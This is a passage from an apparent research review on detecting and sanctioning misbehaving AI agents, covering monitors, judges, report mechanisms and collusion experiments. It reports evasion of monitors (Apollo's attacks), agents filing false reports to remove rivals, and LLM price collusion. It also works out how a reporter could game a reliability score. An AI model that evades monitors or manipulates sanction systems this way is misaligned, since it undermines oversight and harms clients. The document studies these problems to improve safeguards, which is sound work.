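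True and false alarms also received similar scores, so raising the threshold would not have separated them. The stricter standard of proof considered earlier cut false positives much more than it cut detection, but a platform may not be able to achieve this by adjusting a monitor's threshold. Anthropic's second stage achieved it by examining each case again with more care. Yan and colleagues instead trained a model to put the alarms most likely to be false at the front of the queue for human review. When reviewers had time for only 5% of the alarms, they found a third more false ones than with the best earlier method.

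Error rates can also differ between honest agents. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, found false positives on 1.3% of harmless English cases and 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian ones, though the samples were small enough that the true rates could be equal. If the rates do differ that much, penalties that start at one period and double with each flag would magnify the difference. Over 100 tasks, an honest agent working in English would lose about 3 periods, and an equally honest agent working in Ukrainian about 66. The service also caught 94% of the harmful cases written by Claude but only 68% (19 of 28) of those written by Qwen.

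Human reviewers can miss more dangerous actions than an automated monitor does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions, including one that was clearly dangerous. The testers rejected the dangerous action 13.6% of the time, whereas the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. People became less careful as a session went on, and after 50 or more requests they caught about 5%. They did not know that the study was about dangerous commands, so a person hearing an appeal would probably do much better. But a platform will get little protection from human review if it sends every flag to the same tired reviewer.

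Saboteurs who study a judge can lower its detection rate. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past Anthropic's monitor, and 12% of them succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, 7% succeeded.

### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

A platform could save money by asking each agent to check its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in this role by showing them the same action either in a new conversation or as something they had just done in the current one. Models tended to rate the action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that carried out a malicious hidden instruction.

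The effect was stronger for bad work than for good, so the ratings also became less informative. A working patch outscored a faulty one about 99% of the time when a model rated the code in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it rated the code in the same response that produced it. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help.

But just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came mostly from the layout of the conversation, so a platform can avoid most of it by sending the delivered work to an evaluator in a new conversation. The platform should also test the evaluator on work that its own agents produce, because Khullar and colleagues found that tests on fixed examples can make self-monitoring look more reliable than it is.

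Starting a new conversation does not help if the model lacks the knowledge to spot the fault. In one analysis, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used each judge's own answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones. A platform that saves money by using a weaker model as judge may therefore flag its most capable agents for correct answers.

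Judges from different companies can share errors, so combining them helps less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested how well leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two responses. On general questions, each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

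On pairs that tested safety, their average accuracy fell to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. A majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time. A panel of 11 that included five much weaker open models reached 71%, because the weaker models made different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and also found correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they put more effort into the task.

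A second model's agreement is therefore weak support for a heavy penalty. In the database case, asking the client who owns the server would settle more than having five more judges read the same script.

### Competitors that file false reports

A judge can only assess work that it sees, and checking everything takes a lot of resources. Platforms may therefore rely on agents to report one another, which gives dishonest agents a way to harm their competitors. Ye and Steinhardt studied this in three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds.

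- In social media marketing, agents wrote posts advertising products and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users.
- In the chatbot competition, two agents answered the same request and five simulated users chose the better answer.
- In the fishery, agents shared a lake whose stock regrew each round but collapsed if they caught too much.

Each environment had its own rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and the only penalty was permanent removal. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents were the models finetuned on bad advice and insecure code. Others had prompts containing an instruction to win at all costs, a hint that reports could be useful against competitors, or an explicit instruction to use reports that way.

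At first, any report led to the reported agent's removal. In marketing and the chatbot competition, the finetuned bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to abuse reports, but some wrote in their reasoning that reporting could eliminate a competitor. Their reports in the fishery were mostly accurate. An agent there benefits from removing whoever is overfishing, whereas a marketer benefits from removing any rival. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were removed within three rounds.

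Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for handling reports. They scored each one by how many bad agents it removes for each level of harm to good ones. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher scores are better. The ranges cover 12 settings, one for each combination of environment and type of bad agent.

| Mechanism | What follows a report | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The platform removes the accused | 0.74–3.14 |
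| Checked | A small language model checks the report, and the platform removes the accused if the model upholds it | 0.92–5.07 |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but the platform removes the reporter if the model rejects the report | 0.72–6.83 |
| RepVote | Reports count according to the reporter's past reliability, and the model checks the accused once they add up to a threshold | 1.25–7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further rejected report costs the reporter more reliability | 1.77–4.47 |

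Checking reports protected good agents, but a dishonest agent could file another false report in the next round without penalty. Backfire prevented this by removing agents whose reports were rejected. It worked best when bad agents were instructed to abuse reports, because they filed many false ones and were soon removed. But it also removed honest agents when they made mistaken reports or when the small model rejected true ones, as it sometimes did. Against the finetuned agents in the chatbot competition, Backfire did worse than removing agents at random.

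EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Under this mechanism, a rejected report reduces the weight of the reporter's later reports but never removes the reporter. It seems the safest of the five choices for a platform that does not know what kind of dishonest agents it will face.

### How the reliability score works

RepVote estimates how reliable a reporter is from the number of its reports that the model has upheld, u, and rejected, f. The estimate uses a Beta-Binomial model, which treats each report as a coin toss with an unknown chance of being valid and begins with a guess about that chance. Here the guess is equivalent to two upheld reports and one rejected one:

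reliability = (2 + u) / (3 + u + f).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, which is also the threshold for a check, so one report from it is enough to trigger a check. After one rejected report, its reliability falls to 1/2, and the platform then checks an agent it accuses only if someone else reports that agent too.

A dishonest agent can game this score by mixing true and false reports. If two of its reports are upheld for every one rejected, then u = 2f and its reliability is (2 + 2f)/(3 + 3f), which always equals 2/3. It can therefore keep making one false report in every three indefinitely, and each report will still trigger a check.

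Counting each rejected report three times makes false reporting harder, but a reporter can still sustain one false report in seven. EscRepVote increases the weight with each rejection. The first rejected report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, so f of them add up to 3f(f + 1)/2. To keep a reliability of 2/3, a reporter needs twice that total in upheld reports, or 3f(f + 1).

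| Rejected reports | Upheld reports needed, equal weights | Upheld reports needed, triple weight | Upheld reports needed, growing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

Under growing weights, an agent cannot sustain any fixed share of false reports, because the penalty for each one keeps rising while an upheld report always earns the same credit. A patient agent can still file up to 17 false reports out of 1,000 without its reliability falling below 2/3, compared with 333 under equal weights and 142 under triple weights. The proof covers a single reporter with a steady mix of true and false reports. It does not cover errors by the model that checks the reports, agents that time their false reports, or agents that work together.

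The same arithmetic lowers honest reporters' reliability over time. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reliability is still about 68% after 100 reports but only 20% after 1,000, and it then takes four such reporters to trigger a check. A simulation of 15 rounds is too short to reveal this. A ladder of suspensions has the same problem when flags never expire, and letting old rejections fade would probably help here too.

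These results support escalation in judging a reporter's credibility, but they don't show whether escalating penalties for harm would work, because every agent found in violation was permanently removed. Ye and Steinhardt leave temporary suspension to future work. They expect it could reduce the harm from false positives but would also weaken the incentive to follow the rules.

### Victims with a reason to keep quiet

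A platform can also receive too few reports. Ali and Miller show that permanent exclusion can make victims hide what happened to them, even when false accusations are impossible.

In one example, Ann, Bob and Carol work together in pairs. Each pair meets at random times, and only those two know that they met or what happened. When they meet, each player chooses a level of effort, e, which costs that player e² and gives the partner e + e². If both make the same effort, each ends up with e. A player who makes no effort while the partner makes effort e ends up with e + e².

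Suppose each pair meets once per period on average and the players discount the future at 10% per period. If Ann shirks on Bob, she gains an extra e² today. If only Bob punishes her, she loses future cooperation worth 10e. She works honestly as long as e² is at most 10e, so she and Bob can sustain an effort e of up to 10. If Carol always found out and punished her as well, Ann would lose 20e, and she and Bob could sustain an effort of up to 20.

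But Carol finds out only if somebody tells her. Ann could try to reach Carol before Bob does and shirk on her too, and this possibility lowers the sustainable effort to about 13. Even that level depends on Bob telling Carol the truth.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have been working at an effort of 13 when Ann cheats Bob. If Bob tells Carol, both will shun Ann forever, and two players on their own can sustain an effort of only 10. Telling the truth is then worth 10 to Bob today and 100 later, or 110 in total. If he says nothing, Carol still expects the usual arrangement and makes an effort of 13, so Bob can shirk on her and get 13 + 169 = 182 at once. He has less to lose by cheating Carol now that his future with Ann is gone, so he gains from staying silent even though he neither wants to protect Ann nor fears her.

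Bob tells the truth only if the usual effort is no higher than 10, a level two players can sustain on their own. Ali and Miller prove more generally that, in groups of any size, permanent ostracism that relies on voluntary reports never gives players more than they could get if every pair enforced its own agreements.

If Ann will eventually be readmitted, Bob has a reason not to cheat Carol, because he can work with Ann again only if he stays in good standing himself. When players are patient enough and there are more than three of them, temporary ostracism does better than permanent ostracism. The proof covers the case where each offender returns at its own random time. If all offenders returned together, temporary ostracism would do no better than permanent ostracism, because Bob would lose no work with Ann by being ostracized while she was.

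Unlike this village, a platform usually knows that a job took place, because the payment went through escrow. Ali and Miller find that permanent ostracism works again if everyone knows when partners met and the partners can prove what happened. Silence about a known meeting then looks suspicious, so the partners have to reveal everything. But if they can prove only that they met, both would rather claim that all went well.

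Agent platforms probably fall between these cases. The database script is in the log, where a judge can read it without anyone's cooperation. If the provider copies the table while running the job on its own machines, the client may be the only one to notice. The client has Bob's reason to keep quiet only if it has some way of cheating others. An agent that only buys services, with its fee locked in escrow, has little opportunity to cheat, though one that also sells them has more.

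When victims' reports matter, a platform has to be careful how it discourages false ones. Under Backfire, a truthful victim risks removal if the checking model gets the case wrong. If the model misjudged one true report in six, few victims would report a harm they could absorb. Lowering a reporter's credibility instead of removing them is a much smaller threat to truthful victims.

### When every agent keeps its own opinion

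Some systems, such as the draft standard for blockchain trades, leave each agent to decide who is in good standing, so agents can disagree even if they all read the same record.

Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, modelled a population in which each member can help another at a loss to itself. Some always help, some never do, and the rest help only those they consider good. The simplest way to judge members is to count helping as good and refusing as bad. But then, as under GrimK, a member who punishes a bad one by refusing to help gets a bad reputation too.

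Under a more refined norm, refusing to help a bad member counts as good. This works if everyone agrees on who is bad. But suppose A saw Z refuse to help someone, and B saw Z help someone else. A thinks Z is bad and refuses to help. B thinks Z is good, so B now considers A bad and refuses to help A. Anyone who still thinks well of A will then condemn B, and such disagreements spread until cooperation collapses.

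The model's remedy is to "look twice, forgive once". An observer picks two of a member's past actions at random and considers the member good if at least one looks good. Errors affected 2% of attempts to help and 2% of observations, and recipients gained five times what helpers gave up. A population that used this rule cooperated more than 99.8% of the time under either norm, even though nobody shared opinions.

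Under the simple norm, if nearly everyone is in good standing, errors make about 4% of a well-meaning member's actions look bad. An observer who looks at one action therefore wrongly considers the member bad 4% of the time. An observer who looks at two actions and forgives one bad one makes this mistake only when both look bad, about 0.15% of the time. Without forgiveness, looking at two actions raises the mistake rate to almost 8%, because the observer condemns the member if either looks bad.

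Even within the model, the rule cannot spread among members who never help, because a few discriminating newcomers find too few partners. It is also lenient toward members who misbehave only part of the time. A member who helps half the time looks good to about 74% of observers. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that such a member can invade a population in which everyone uses the same rule, although a mixture of tolerant and strict observers can keep it out.

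For agent platforms, the important assumption is that observers misjudge only 2% of actions, good or bad. The judge in the running example misses 80% of harmful tasks. If observers used this judge to check two tasks and forgave one flag, an agent that does harm on every task would stay in good standing with 96% of them. With a judge that catches 83% of harmful tasks, it would still be in good standing with 31%.

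Observers need more observations when their judge is weak. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, a 2023 study by Schmid and colleagues, shows that privately kept scores based on many observations can also sustain cooperation when information is noisy. If observers look at 20 tasks and forgive one flag, the running example's judge leaves 98% of honest agents in good standing and only 7% of agents that do harm on every task. But observers have to wait for those 20 tasks, and a harmful agent does damage on all of them.

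## Whether sanctions change what AI agents do

Correctly flagging an agent prevents further harm only if the sanction stops the agent or changes its behaviour. Researchers have looked for such changes in agents that learn by trial and error and in agents built on language models, and the results vary widely.

### Pricing algorithms that punish and forgive

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the highest rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such agents learn at the same time, so each one's rewards depend on what the others are learning to do.

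Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simulated firms compete on price using a simple method called Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table that estimates how much each price is worth in present and future profit, given the prices the firms have recently charged. After every period it corrects one entry:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

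The learning rate, η, determines how quickly new experience replaces old. Suppose η = 0.15, the discount factor δ = 0.95, and an agent values undercutting its rival at 20. The agent undercuts and earns 3, but the rival then cuts its own price, leaving the agent in a situation worth 10. The agent's estimate of the value of undercutting falls to 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (3 + 9.5) ≈ 18.9. After enough such experiences, undercutting can look worse than keeping the price high, even though nobody has told the agent about punishment.

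The firms learned to charge well above the competitive price without communicating or being told to cooperate, though this took hundreds of thousands of periods. If one firm cut its price, the other lowered its own for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

Forgiveness between colluding firms harms their customers. If every price cut started a permanent price war, customers would soon pay competitive prices. They keep overpaying because the firms forgive the cut and raise prices again. The value of forgiveness between agents therefore depends on the cooperation it restores, and a platform has no reason to encourage it between providers that are keeping prices high together.

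Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, adapted Green and Porter's cartel model, in which a low price may result from weak demand instead of cheating. The algorithms again learned to collude. Both real price cuts and weak demand set off price wars, which were harsh at first and then faded.

Learning algorithms can settle on either permanent or temporary punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning firms learn grim trigger, where they never return to high prices after a deviation. The algorithms in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to punish for just one period. The length of punishment seems to depend on the market and how the algorithms learn, so a platform can't use these results to decide how long a suspension should be.

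It is also doubtful that the price cuts work as deterrents. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same kind of market, then switched off learning to examine the result. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut for a period, its rival's price fell from about 1.78 to 1.47, the competitive level. In 98% of pairs, both firms then returned to their earlier prices, after about five periods on average.

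But the rival also cut its price when the first firm raised its own, and a cartel has little reason to punish a price increase. In nine out of ten pairs, prices ended up in the same pattern from any starting point. These prices would have recovered from any disturbance, so their recovery is not evidence of a rule for punishing and forgiving.

Some cheating stayed profitable despite the price cuts. Undercutting for one period lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation raised a firm's profit by 17.5% on average. The firms kept prices high because they never tried that deviation, but an operator who systematically tested their fixed behaviour might well find it.

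When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, cooperation mostly collapsed. Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The agents' learned behavior worked only with the partner they had trained with. Agents on an open platform often meet agents they have not trained with, so the platform cannot rely on them to bring a workable system of punishment.

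### Sanctions as part of training

Sanctions applied during training can change how agents behave. In *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained agents to forage where one kind of berry was poisonous but took effect only later. Agents learned to avoid this berry better when others punished them for eating it, because the punishment was easier to connect with the berry than the delayed illness was. They did better still when the group also punished eating a harmless berry, because this pointless rule gave them more practice in enforcement.

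In *A Learning Agent That Acquires Social Norms from Public Sanctions in Decentralized Multi-Agent Settings*, Vinitsky and colleagues let agents see every sanction in their group. The agents learned to predict which behaviour the group disapproved of, and had a built-in motive to punish as the group did. Norms emerged, and some helped the group cooperate. Publishing sanctions can therefore teach agents that have not been punished themselves, but it can also spread a bad norm.

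Neither experiment was about how long an exclusion should last. The Imperial College simulation did vary the length, but its agents could not learn.

A designer can also put the penalty into the learning rule. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which Q-learning platforms learned to collude on prices. The researchers then penalized platforms whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

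Once an agent stops learning, a penalty may have no effect on its behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their trained agents, with learning off, against an opponent playing grim trigger. The agents could have kept a profitable high price by cooperating, but they undercut the opponent and incurred permanent punishment. A language-model agent is in a similar position if its operator does not retrain it, except that a sanction can still influence it through the text in its prompt.

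### A ladder of sanctions for language models

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether such text, backed by real penalties, changes what language models do. Two firms run by models repeatedly decided how much of each of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on a different product. They could not talk to each other, but each saw the last 30 rounds of market history and kept notes on its plans and what it had learned.

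The researchers ran the game 90 times under each of three conditions. In one, the firms had no rules against collusion. In another, their prompts contained a written prohibition on collusion and market division. In the third, they faced a ladder of sanctions:

- A first violation brought a public warning with no fine.
- Further violations brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
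- Persistent coordination could lead to suspension for a fixed time, such as five rounds.

A simple program, not a language model, checked for signs of collusion. Warnings and suspensions expired after a set time. A fined firm could return to good standing through clean behaviour, and two clean rounds earned it a credit it could use to reduce its fines. The researchers call the set of states and the permitted moves between them a governance graph. Each round, the prompt to both firms included their current status and how to recover.

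| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% of runs | 71% |
| Written prohibition | 44% | 69% |
| Ladder of sanctions | 5.6% | 24% |

The ladder reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models. The prohibition had no reliable effect. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it, scoring 3.6 instead of 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4.

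Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the ladder with a deterrence condition. Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from colluding, p the probability that the evidence leads to sanctions, and S the expected loss from those sanctions, with later losses discounted. Collusion does not pay if

pS ≥ Δπ.

If colluding brings an extra profit Δπ of $400 and is sanctioned with probability p = 0.5, the sanction S must be at least $800 to offset the gain. If firms competing honestly are also sanctioned, with probability a, the condition becomes (p − a)S ≥ Δπ, like the one for fixed-length suspensions. With a = 0.1, S must be at least $1,000.

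The experiment did not estimate p or S, so the fall in collusion does not confirm that the ladder worked for this reason. Fines and notices always came together, so the results don't show how much of the fall was due to the money and how much to the models following advice.

The program also penalised firms for specialising, and its notices recommended diversifying, while the researchers measured collusion by how specialised and concentrated production was. Firms could therefore have scored well by making both products while still producing too little of each. Total profits did fall by 16%, which suggests that customers benefited, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

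The ways for agents to recover from penalties are equally hard to assess. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied features such as the timing of credits when they designed the ladder, but do not report what difference each one made. Their main comparison is between the whole ladder and no ladder, so it cannot separate the effects of forgiveness and penalties. Across 90 runs, firms used only 24 credits but received 427 fines. In round 25, one GPT-5 Mini firm was still on the highest penalty level 14 rounds after its last fine, because it had yet to complete a clean round.

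The experiment is also a weak test of exclusion, as most of its evidence is about warnings and fines that escalate. There were only 12 suspensions, because the program rejected 244 requests for suspension when coordination had not lasted long enough. That restriction was probably sensible in a market with two firms, since suspending one gives the other a monopoly.

### When agents must punish one another

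Sanctions have looked much less useful in experiments where the agents themselves do the punishing. These experiments use public-goods games, in which each player decides how many tokens to put into a shared pot. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by free-riding, which means keeping its own tokens while benefiting from the others' contributions.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available language models, in a game where four agents could put tokens into a shared pot. Each agent received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In some games, agents could then pay one token to take three from another player.

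In comparable experiments with people, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. It lowered them for every size of Qwen model, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The largest model contributed 7.5 tokens with the option to punish and 8.0 without it.

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which gives an agent a reason to contribute less. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but contributions still did not rise. The pattern of punishment also changed with the wording of the prompt, and Teo does not treat it as settled. When the software could not read an agent's answer, it recorded no punishment, so some intended punishments never happened.

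The agents may not have known that they were being punished. The prompts in the paper's appendix list earlier contributions and earnings before the agent chooses its next contribution, but they don't mention past punishments or the possibility of future ones. If the games with punishment used the same prompts, an agent could only have guessed from lower earnings that somebody had punished it, and the result would be a poor test of deterrence.

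Even with a clear notice, these models might not have responded. People usually contribute less as a public-goods game goes on, but the Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose. They also kept contributing when the prompt announced the final round. Teo concludes that the models recognise a type of game and stick to a level of play, rather than working out what to do as the game develops. Stronger models in another study defected in the last round, so this weakness may not apply to current agents.

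In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. People in a similar game punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Every language model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished at all.

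Llama 3.3, a model not trained in step-by-step reasoning, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people did. It nearly always joined the group with sanctions but hardly ever punished. Models trained to reason contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens and usually chose the group without sanctions.

The experiment does not show that sanctions were useless, because the agents could always choose either group. Llama's high contributions may have come from a cooperative disposition, from rewards or from the possibility of punishment. One of o1-mini's explanations suggests that it might respond to enforcement, since it reasoned that free-riding was its best strategy because the group it had joined could not enforce cooperation. An agent that reasons this way cooperates poorly without enforcement, but it weighs what it stands to gain and lose, as deterrence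 requires.

An experiment with exclusion supports this interpretation. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) repeated the human experiment on gossip and ostracism with GPT-4o agents. The agents played a public-goods game in groups of four, with new partners every round. In one condition, agents could send notes about a player to that player's future partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude a player from the next round, which took two votes.

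Agents that had personas and thought about the other players contributed more when gossip was possible, but adding exclusion made no significant difference. When the researchers then had each agent consider the best strategy for maximising its long-term earnings before it acted, adding exclusion raised contributions above the level with gossip alone. When agents considered their emotions instead, they contributed less with exclusion than with gossip alone.

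Cross and colleagues were looking for prompts that reproduced human behaviour, so it is unsurprising that one did. Still, whether the same model responded to the same one-round exclusion depended on what it was prompted to think about. A platform that tests its sanctions on one agent cannot assume that another agent built on the same model will react the same way.

### Agents voting on exile

Agents may also be unwilling to exclude anyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery and govern it by majority vote. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs, which could limit catches, move money or permanently remove members. Before each vote, software ran the proposed law on a copy of the game and showed the agents its effects.

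In the harshest version, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents. Across all versions of the game, 17% of proposed laws had a preview that named someone for exile, and fewer than 2% of those laws passed.

To find out why, Rehm took one law from an earlier game and changed when it would take effect. When the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, 8% of votes were in favour, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Two-thirds of the voters' explanations for the delayed version mentioned that someone could be removed, so they had not overlooked that possibility.

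The timing of a removal affected support more than whether the preview named the victim. Even when the preview showed that one agent would leave immediately but didn't name it, support was only 15%. When the removal was delayed, naming the victim reduced support by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter, but by only about 5 if it was another agent. Agents seem to object to immediate removals in general, and to delayed ones mainly when they are the victims.

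Agents that vote on each case may therefore fail to expel a member even when their rules call for it. Unlike Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, the fishery had no rule that also expelled members who failed to vote against a defector. A platform can avoid the problem by fixing the penalty in advance and applying it automatically.

These agents were deciding whom to remove because food was short, and the victim had usually done nothing wrong. They might be quicker to expel an agent that had stolen a client's data. One result suggests that the reason for a removal affects their support for it. When a note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, support for removing another agent fell by 28 points, because the law met none of these conditions. A note saying the removed agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points. Rehm did not test a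 removal that met the conditions, so it is unclear whether a warning and proof would have made the agents more willing to expel an offender.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with language models differ in several ways at once, which makes it difficult to isolate a single cause.

| Experiment | Who punishes | What agents are told | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | The platform, automatically | Status, fines and how to recover, every round | Much less collusion |
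| Cross and colleagues | Other agents, by vote | That a vote can exclude them for a round | More cooperation than with gossip alone, but only after thinking about earnings |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Other agents, at their own expense | The rules and recent sanctions | No comparison without a sanctioning option |
| Teo | Other agents, at their own expense | Past contributions and earnings; punishments do not appear in the printed prompts | Slightly less cooperation |

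It probably matters who punishes. Agents in these games rarely punished, punished the wrong players, or voted against exclusion. A program that applies a published rule does not have to give up tokens to punish, and it does not single out the most generous player. This favours leaving enforcement to the platform, provided its judge is more reliable than the agents.

Knowing about the sanction matters at least as much. The firms in the successful experiment read their status before every decision. They also kept notes, but hardly needed them to remember a fine, because the next prompt repeated it. A platform can therefore partly address Johnson's concern about agents without memory by putting an agent's record and the next penalty into every job description. This will not deter an agent built to ignore such text or one acting on an attacker's instructions.

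Memory does not explain the failures, because the agents in the public-goods games also saw earlier rounds. Model ability might explain some of them, because Qwen 2.5 is older than the models that responded to fines, and most versions in the experiment were small. A more capable agent may understand a penalty better but may also be better at finding behaviour that escapes it.

Nobody retrained the language models in any of these experiments. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using sanctions as training feedback, which could make good behaviour last after the notices stop. They also warn that agents may learn to stay just below the penalty thresholds, and training on the same monitor could strengthen that habit. An operator that retrains a sanctioned agent should therefore test it with a different judge before returning it to work.

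These differences affect the choice between the three rules. An escalating penalty that begins with a warning relies on the agent or its operator reading the warning and responding. If neither does, a harmful agent will do about five more harmful jobs before the running example's judge flags it again. A platform can check whether warnings work by comparing how often agents cause harm before and after they receive one. The comparison would also help it decide whether to set suspension lengths for deterrence or only for incapacitation.

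## How AI agents lose and regain trust in each other

A platform can readmit an agent after a sanction, but it can't make other agents trust it. Client agents may keep checking everything the agent delivers, or avoid hiring it, long after its suspension ends. How soon these clients stop seems to depend heavily on which models they run on.

### Trust measured by unpaid checks

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how much agents paid to check each other's work. Four agents, A to D, could escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each agent knew only its own part, which was the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it could see which agents had endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent could pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password for the team.

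A correct password freed every surviving agent, while a wrong one killed the agent that gave it. If nobody volunteered, the game eliminated one agent at random. Each agent that escaped scored the number of coins it had left, and the others scored zero.

The same model played A, B and C. D followed a script that determined whether it answered correctly in each game. Nobody told the other agents when D was wrong, so they had to infer it from conflicting endorsements or from a volunteer's death.

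Some models check often regardless of who their partners are. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, and counted checking less than that version did as trust.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | D always right | After D failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
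| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four models checked roughly 60–85% less when D was always right. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checking by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

One early failure affected the models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as if it had no history with D, although D made no mistakes in the next ten games. Sonnet checked no more than it did when D had never failed. Chen found that trust generally recovered more slowly than it formed. D could earn trust within a few games if it started with a clean record, but only gradually after an early failure. When the 11 games ended, most models were still checking more than they would have checked a reliable teammate.

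The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7% without memory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet still aimed only about a quarter of their checks at D, which Chen interprets as rechecking the whole team, including teammates that had never erred. This fits Opus, whose figures imply about 1.6 checks per game on the other teammates, up from 1.2 when D was reliable, but not Sonnet, whose total didn't rise. If client agents behave like Opus, one faulty provider could make them check every other provider more often too.

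Across the games with scripted failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most but survived only 44% of the time, compared with about 84% for GPT-5.1 and the two Claude models. In 99% of its deaths, nobody had volunteered that round. However, the game penalizes waiting, and indecision was the main cause of death for every model. Suspicion would do less damage on a platform where a client can wait a day for a second opinion.

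The best level of trust also depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins per game with a reliable D but 1.92 when D failed in the first two games, while Sonnet's score fell only from 3.08 to 2.71. These comparisons are tentative because Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model, and the version with a reliable D only five times.

### Two failures in a row

Chen also tested whether the spacing of failures mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so the spacing mainly affected whom the agents checked.

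Part of Opus's gap comes from how Chen averaged the results. The averages cover the nine games in which D was right, and when the failures were spread out, three of those games came before the second failure. Adjusting for this narrows Opus's gap from 16 percentage points to about 10 but leaves Sonnet's unchanged.

The timing of D's failures also mattered. When D failed in games 4 and 5, after building up a good record, Opus was less suspicious of D in the last three games than when D had failed at the start, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious.

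Adjacent failures probably don't deserve this much extra suspicion. With the judge in the running example, an agent flagged on two consecutive tasks is 95% likely to be harmful, and three clean tasks between the flags lower this to 92%. But once the agent has completed nine clean tasks in total, the probability is 76% whether or not the two flags were consecutive.

That calculation assumes that an agent is permanently either honest or harmful. If faults come and go, two adjacent failures followed by nine clean games suggest one fault that somebody has since repaired, while a failure that returns after three clean games suggests the fault remains. The Claude models therefore focused most on D when its failures were adjacent, which should have reassured them more.

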